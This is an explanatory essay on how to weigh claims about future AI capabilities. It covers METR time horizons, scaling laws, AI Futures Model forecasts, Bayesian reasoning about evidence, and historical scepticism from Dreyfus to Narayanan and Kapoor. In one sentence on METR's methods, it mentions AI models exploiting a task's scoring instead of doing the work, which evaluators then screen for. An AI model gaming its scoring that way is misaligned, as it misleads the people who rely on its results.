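# Judging claims about future AI capabilities: evidence, sources and motives

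## What a claim about future AI rests on

Researchers, companies and forecasters have long predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will match or surpass people at most kinds of work, and some now expect this within a few years. Such predictions are capability claims, which state that an AI system can do, or will be able to do, a particular kind of task. Anyone with the program and a contract can check the claim "This program can summarise a contract". No one can check the claim "Within ten years a program will run a law firm" this way, because the program does not exist yet, so anyone judging it has to rely on tests of current systems, the pace of past progress and what experts say.

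The largest claims concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky listed three ways AI could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then remakes the world. It could do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons could drive a change of that size by themselves. None of these requires a machine that resembles a human mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that readers tend to picture too small a change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across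 recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

An AI may be able to do a job without being used for it anywhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when society visibly changes. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

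### One claim taken apart

The claim "by 2028 an AI will do a month of a programmer's work unaided" has research behind it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Getting from their test results to the claim takes four steps.

The observation is that a model passed certain tests. Kwa and colleagues gave AI models 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of the same tasks. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a "time horizon" of 110 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time at tasks that took people that long.

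The trend is the series of such scores over several years. In 2019 the best model's horizon was two seconds, and the horizon then doubled about every seven months.

The projection continues the trend. A working month is about 167 hours, six and a half doublings up from 110 minutes, and at seven months each that takes a little under four years, to the end of 2028. (o3 sat above the fitted line, so the line itself arrives later, in mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues give an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, though their introduction puts the far end at mid-2031.)

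The interpretation is that the test stands for the job: a program that passes month-long test tasks could do a programmer's month.

Any one of these four can fail while the others hold. The observation, for example, can be imprecise. In a later, larger version of the tests, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. The scores of strong models depend heavily on those few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even large errors of this kind have a limited effect on the predicted date. If every horizon were ten times too long but the doubling time were right, models would reach the month-long task 3.3 doublings later, a delay of less than two years.

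A faulty trend does more harm, and it can come from good scores. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the time by ten and look the same on the chart. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that progress can be called steady or accelerating only on a scale where each step represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does, and that no measure of AI capability has that property.

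Even if the trend is real, its pace can change. Kwa and colleagues expected that the automation of AI research would speed it up and that limits on computing power could slow it down. Their interval for the date accounts for neither, and they say that changes in the trend and doubts about realism make up most of their uncertainty. So far the projection seems to have been too slow. METR updated its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that the best models now complete tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A month is two doublings beyond a week, so the same method now predicts month-long tasks by the summer of 2027.

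Most of the current dispute is over interpretation. METR's human testers were new to each task, as a new hire would be. When Kwa and colleagues took real repair jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, which nobody has measured, a contractor's month would be between one and four days for an experienced insider. Figures from inside the companies also suggest shorter horizons. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialty. The 46% rate is roughly the success rate that defines METR's horizon, but these research tasks were at most a tenth as long as that horizon. The comparison is rough because the two organisations did not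 time the same people on the same tasks. However, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap at 80% reliability, with horizons inferred from benchmark scores 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

AI may take even longer to manage work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kwa and colleagues found that although models did worse on messier tasks, they improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones. If that pattern holds, AI's performance on real work would lag behind its test results but keep improving.

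A failed link removes a reason to believe the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. For example, an AI might do a month of a programmer's work in 2028 by a route that no test had tracked.

### Taking somebody's word

Few people examine the links for themselves. Most rely on testimony from expert surveys, forecasts by named people and company statements.

Surveys are the broadest basis for claims about future AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. The median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. Sarma and colleagues, who report both figures, attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time it takes to put a technology to use and partly to the wording of the question. They add that experts know the systems well but have no track record at predicting this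 event, because it has not happened yet.

A named forecaster can at least build a track record. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the forecasts much too conservative. Readers could follow that correction because the forecast had numbers and a date. By contrast, they cannot retrace the reasoning behind Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, because it rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". Many of these were with three friends in the field, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed the conversations and the friendships,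 and warned that the three were not a representative sample.

Company statements often mix goals, measurements and forecasts. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might "totally fail". In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that the company had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. By "intern" OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 is still a goal, though OpenAI reports strong progress towards it. Companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, but they also have a stake in what outsiders believe.

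### What "evidence" means

In probability theory, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more likely: it is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

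The prior odds are the odds someone gave the claim before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards.

Suppose somebody thinks the claim about the programmer's month has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then METR reports that models complete week-long tasks. This person thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%. The person then considers OpenAI's internal figures, which they judge half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds fall to 3 to 8, or 27%. The inputs are invented, and another person could defend different ones.

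The rule also helps prevent counting the same evidence twice. Newsroom America and Faisal both wrote about the same METR update. A second outlet would have covered METR's results whether or not the claim is true, so the second article has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds almost no evidence to the first.

The rule doesn't require anyone to have seen the thing in question. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by the blogger elsiejang1, gives the example of Neptune. In 1846 Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier correctly inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. In both cases there was evidence for an unobserved planet, but not proof. Similarly, test scores from 2026 can make a forecast about 2028 more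 or less likely, but someone who takes them into account can still be wrong.

Some observations, though, do not change the odds. elsiejang1 quotes a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on whether AI will automate AI research. People who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain most of what happens. When models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a real bottleneck, while those who expect rapid progress see poor tools that someone will soon fix. If both views made the struggle equally likely, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's opinion about which view is right.

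Many people use "evidence" more narrowly. They may mean a peer-reviewed study, a controlled experiment (which compares like groups that differ in one respect), or a demonstration of the system doing the task. Nobody can demonstrate a 2028 capability until a system has it. There are few peer-reviewed studies because, as Sarma and colleagues note, most of the influential forecasting work appears on blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than in journals. So one person can say that there is no evidence for a claim while another says that the evidence favours it, even if they agree on all the facts. The 60% and the 20% in the example were somebody's own estimates, so a rule that admits only experiments would leave less room for wishful numbers, but it would also discard weaker observations that bear on the question.

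### Where a claim comes from

How much weight an observation deserves depends on where it came from. The answers to six questions cover most of this: who measured, what exactly they measured, under which conditions, who paid for the work, who else can check the result, and which qualifications came with the claim.

METR made the measurements behind the claim about a programmer's month, using software tasks. Even specialists can find it hard to establish exactly what has been measured. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit, because a milestone can be clearly defined and still lack public measurements to extrapolate from. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the test conditions, which were self-contained tasks with clear instructions that a computer can score. It also warns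 that the tests then in use gave unreliable results above 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month.

It is sometimes easy to find out who paid for the work. The audit's author had no outside funding and declares no financial interest in the organisations the audit discusses. RAND funded the report by Sarma and colleagues from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Sarma and colleagues also disclose in the opening pages that language models drafted most of the text and that they checked every reference themselves.

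How much of the evidence outsiders can check varies widely, even between two pieces of work by one organisation. METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, explains that METR had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact confidential material.

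Qualifications are the part of a claim most easily lost. The claim that "by 2028 an AI will do a month of a programmer's work unaided" omits several that Kwa and colleagues made. They wrote of software tasks that AI completes half the time; the tasks it completed with 80% reliability were four to six times shorter. Mid-2028 was the early end of their range, and they made the whole prediction conditional: "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks".

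## The case for extrapolating from measured trends

Anyone with an opinion about AI in 2028 is extrapolating from something, even if only a feeling about how fast things usually change. Trend forecasters extrapolate from published numbers, many of which come from METR's time horizons. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks computing power, spending and test scores. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, turns measurements like these into dated forecasts.

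Proponents of extrapolation argue that measured trends have been steadier than people's opinions. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Anyone who rejects a projection is also forecasting that the trend will slow before it reaches the target. A critic can also dispute a projection in detail, by changing the starting point, pace or target and seeing how far the date moves.

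### Scaling laws, and why loss is not capability

The trust in trend lines goes back to scaling laws. A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts: the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in the computing power spent on training:

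loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that ten times the computing power lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11%. Some of the relationships in the paper held while the quantity being scaled up grew more than ten-million-fold. A company could therefore train small models, extend the trend line, and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying for it.

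But no formula predicts from an 11% lower loss whether a model can repair a particular program. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool, and published Anthropic's loss curve with the post.

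In November 2026, OpenAI published a post giving the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) responded with *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under a power law, loss should instead fall by a little less each year if computing power grows by the same factor every year.

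gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, has a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model codenamed Spud, finished around March 2026, then applied two years of research at once. If so, the kink shows one company catching up, and the line should flatten once the backlog is gone. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

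Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader capability indexes, Epoch AI's ECI (which combines scores from many tests) and METR's MCI, did not. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing many tokens. For now, a forecaster who extrapolates loss would expect much faster progress in 2027 than one who extrapolates either index.

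### Building a time horizon

METR's time horizon is closer to work than loss is, and it starts from people. METR pays contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can with the same instructions the AI gets. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For one attempt of an hour and one of four hours, that is two hours, so a single slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average.)

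AI models then attempt each task six times, inside a program that gives them tools. Staff review suspicious runs to catch any where the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

Next METR fits a curve to each model's results. With *t* for the time people need, *H* for the model's horizon and *b* for how steeply success falls off on longer tasks, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

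When a task's length *t* equals the model's 50% horizon *H*, the chance of success is 50%. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two horizons give a *b* of about 0.8, which means GPT-5 has roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

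A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the data up to March 2025, but the exponential fitted much better. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (the usually quoted "seven months"), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. So changing mainly the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

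Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all horizons by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks are longer than measured and the true trend is steeper. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

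Fithian found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with an hour. Some of the speed-up since 2024 could therefore have happened because those tasks are similarly hard, not because models improved faster. But Fithian also found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises about as METR assumes, and horizons have kept growing fast there. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

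### From a trend to a date

Turning the trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. From a present horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's tests could reliably measure in the spring of 2026, reaching a working month of 167 hours requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The table also gives figures for a working year of 2,000 hours and for 80% reliability. The 80% figures assume that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

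| Target, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's task, 50% reliability | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| A month's task, 80% reliability | 5.7 | 23 months | 40 months |
| A year's task, 50% reliability | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| A year's task, 80% reliability | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

Two people who accept the same data can make forecasts that differ by more than four years, mostly because they define success differently.

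In January 2026, applying the formula to Opus 4.5's horizon would have given a late-November forecast of 19 hours using METR's doubling time since 2019, 36 hours using the one since 2023, and 89 hours using the one since 2024. By late November the best models had reached about a working week, according to the report that Faisal cites, which is close to the middle forecast. The match was partly luck, because METR had changed its tests in the meantime and its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. Still, the long-run trend gave only about half the reported figure, and a forecast of no further progress would have been too low by a factor of seven or eight.

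### Curves that steepen

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. The month-long task at 50% reliability then arrives after 12 months, only slightly sooner than the 13.5 months it would take if every doubling took four months. The year-long task at 80% reliability arrives after 25 months instead of 37. The shrinking intervals add up to ten times the first one, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length.

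The forecast behind *AI 2027* gave considerable weight to a curve of this kind. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the forecast gave little reason for that particular shape, attached no uncertainty to the 10%, and used a curve that fit METR's earlier data badly. titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had circulated showed a different curve from the one their model produced. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed that titotal had found real mistakes, including the graph, and corrected the model. Lifland still expected growth to be faster than exponential. People who expect this usually argue that going from one-year to two-year tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also argue that humans have no fixed limit on the length of project they can complete, so an AI that fully matched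 them would have no finite horizon either.

The argument about skills is plausible, but it leaves open when the steepening starts and how strong it is. A commenter noticed this problem early, in the thread where tdo posted GPT-5's results, and pointed out that the graph's steepening line reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August.

The data since then show a faster pace, though perhaps from a single step up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, built from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks Epoch AI's index down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and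 each company's trend line was about straight before and after. If each company sped up only once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning, then a curve that keeps steepening is the wrong curve to fit.

The faster pace may even be temporary. Reinforcement learning can grow from a small share of training to a large one only once, and *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that the lasting effect of this growth would be to bring the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* likewise expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That had not happened by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

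### How the AI Futures Model gets its dates

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with its AI Futures Model. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model is based on "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software, so a method that halves the computing needed for a result doubles effective compute. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think an Automated Coder would have, estimate how much effective compute that corresponds to, and project when the leading company will reach that amount. In the model, AI that speeds up coding also speeds up the search for better software, so earlier progress speeds up later progress.

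The choice of target can shift a forecast by months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, largely because of new METR data. In the simple formula, that brings the date forward by 15 months over ten doublings. He had also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The reason given for this second change was "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", not a measurement.

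In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and because people disagree strongly about how much the curve should steepen. They added two other ways of setting the target, one based on company revenue and one on uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it.

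The measure they most like to extrapolate is uplift. Because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2 for coding at the leading companies, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

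The present uplift matters much more. A METR study measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff put theirs at 4. With everything else unchanged, starting at 1.2 gives a forecast of 33 months, and starting at 4 gives 13. The largest uncertainty used to be about a future threshold, which nobody can observe. It is now about a present quantity that better studies could measure more precisely, which is an improvement even if the range of forecast dates is no narrower yet. The pace is still partly a judgement. Anthropic's surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five, partly because he gave weight to colleagues' impressions.

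Revenue has the advantage of not depending on METR's choice of tasks. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the latest doubling time for time horizons. How much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in is still a guess.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues call "somewhat encouraging". The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had picked the inputs to each method. The three forecasters also disagree with one another, even though they use the same model and data. Their medians for the Automated Coder are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), all assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows. The dates by which they are 90% confident it will arrive range from April 2030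 to October 2070. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* for February 2026, has eight parameters and predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated around 2032.

### How long trends last

All these methods assume that the trend will continue. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defends this assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A sigmoid is an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but says this gives no reason to expect it now. He argues that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should assume they are seeing it at a random point in its lifetime. The chance that it lasts to a given age is then its present age divided by that age. AI's current trend began around 2019, so it is seven years old. Its chance of reaching nine is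 7/9, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or about 22%. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

This calculation requires choosing which trend to count. Time horizons have been growing for seven years, but the faster pace dates from 2024. That pace is about three years old, so it has a 1 − 3/5, or 40%, chance of ending within two years. For the steep fall in OpenAI's loss, which was ten months old in December 2026, the figure is 71%. The argument therefore supports continued growth better than growth at the present speed. The difference is modest for month-long tasks. Even if horizons had returned to doubling every seven months right after November 2026, models would still progress from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working month by early 2028.

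Alexander also lists forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. UN demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would steady, and energy forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would stop accelerating. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, fitted a flattening curve to METR's data, and the next model's result was far above it. Alexander chose these examples to make a point, and a fair test would need a sample that included trends that stopped. Alexander gives one such example, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

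A ceiling could be close without being visible in the data. On a logistic S-curve, the percentage shortfall from a pure exponential equals the share of the ceiling already reached, so a horizon at a tenth of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential line. The interval around the 12-hour estimate that Cotra reported is far wider than that, so the shortfall wouldn't be visible. METR similarly explains that it doesn't fit S-curves because, with no slowdown in the data, tiny differences between points lead to wildly different ceilings. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore almost no evidence against a ceiling ten times higher than today's horizon. For a horizon of one working week, that ceiling would be 400 hours, enough for the month-long task but not for the year-long one.

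More points on the same chart will not settle this soon, but knowing what drives the trend might. Epidemiologists can predict when an outbreak will peak because they know how the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. AI forecasters have only part of that kind of knowledge. They can see which data centres companies are building, and Sarma and colleagues count computing power and investment among the inputs that do help predict progress. They know much less about whether researchers will keep finding new methods, or why scaling laws hold. Alexander challenges sceptics to say what will run out and when, or else accept the default odds. That challenge is therefore reasonable for the next few years, but weaker for forecasts that reach into the 2030s.

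### Tasks with no trend to extend

Extrapolation also has critics who think it is too cautious. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that trends predict progress well on tasks AI can already do to some degree, but badly on tasks it cannot do at all, because those have no scores to extend. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not include question answering, programming, mathematics or image generation. Extending the trends in the table would have predicted improvements in what AI could already do, but not these abilities.

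Erdil sees the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work, by wages, that language models could affect, took the 23% of it that would be worth automating, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for a slightly better version of existing models, but it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do in those ten years.

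For such tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which proves that a system of its size can do them. AI companies already have about as much computing power as a brain uses and, in most areas, as much data as a person takes in. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers have so far used at most about 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the number needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between those two figures. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance of reaching human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for doubts about the model, then argues that the true figure is higher.

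The criticism of trends is stronger than the alternative. The 20% comes almost entirely from assuming that all the steps are equally likely, which no measurement supports. METR's time horizons at least change with how well new models perform. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels, so some abilities that seem to appear suddenly may have been improving for years on tasks nobody was scoring.

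## The case for demanding demonstrated results

Extending a trend to a target assumes that the methods behind the trend can reach that target. Some sceptics refuse to assume this and want to see a system do what people claim it will do, or at least evidence that the forecasting method has worked on similar events before. The argument is almost as old as AI research.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

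In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), compared such predictions with the results. It reported that a chess program Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Machine translation had also disappointed. Researchers had an automatic dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field, but researchers mostly learned how complicated language is. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

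Two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Sometimes each step just takes more effort than the last. At other times the goal requires "entirely different techniques", and more effort with the old ones is wasted. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating any advance as progress towards the final goal. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same mistake in more recent announcements, such as one that called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence".

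An early success is evidence that progress will continue only if it would have been less likely on a path that stops short, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. Suppose that in 2019, when the best time horizon was two seconds, someone gave a 50% chance that some obstacle would stop progress before horizons reached a working year. Reaching a working year takes about 22 doublings, and models have now made about 16 of them. If the obstacle was equally likely to be at any of the 22, the chance that there is one ahead has fallen to 21%. But if this person always expected any obstacle to lie beyond the working week, perhaps because longer projects need a kind of judgement that short tests don't require, the chance is still 50%, because the first 16 doublings would have happened with or without an obstacle.

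So Dreyfus's objection is strongest when a sceptic can say what the later steps need that the earlier ones didn't. Dreyfus did this for chess. He argued that good play requires a player to sense which part of the board matters before working through any moves, and that digital computers could only work through moves. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus was treating a failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none existed. Papert was right about chess, since Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Dreyfus was right that the methods of 1965 would not be enough for translation, which took neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. But these ran on digital computers, and Dreyfus had expected that such abilities would need "computers of an entirely different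 sort".

### What could justify a probability

Many newer claims about AI include a percentage. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examine one such claim, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence and would not be impressed by the number. They see three ways a forecaster could answer a sceptic.

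One way to estimate a probability is to look at similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which set of drivers they use. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

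A forecaster could also use a well-tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Physics and nuclear test data show how large an asteroid would have to be for the dust from its impact to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI progress. Some forecasters estimate how much computation the brain performs and assume that an AI would need about as much, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids.

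Lastly, a forecaster could offer no explanation and rely on a good record. That works only if the record is for similar questions. Someone who predicts elections well has no special authority on alien landings. Very small probabilities are also hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which one was better. They assume that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but nobody has a record that long either. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers a thousandfold without the record ever revealing it.

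Estimates vary as much as we would expect from this argument. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, was 0.38%.

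Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events are still useful, including for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus and says so at the start. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the original essay raised a more damaging objection by asking how they can know which policies would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it.

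### From catastrophe to capability

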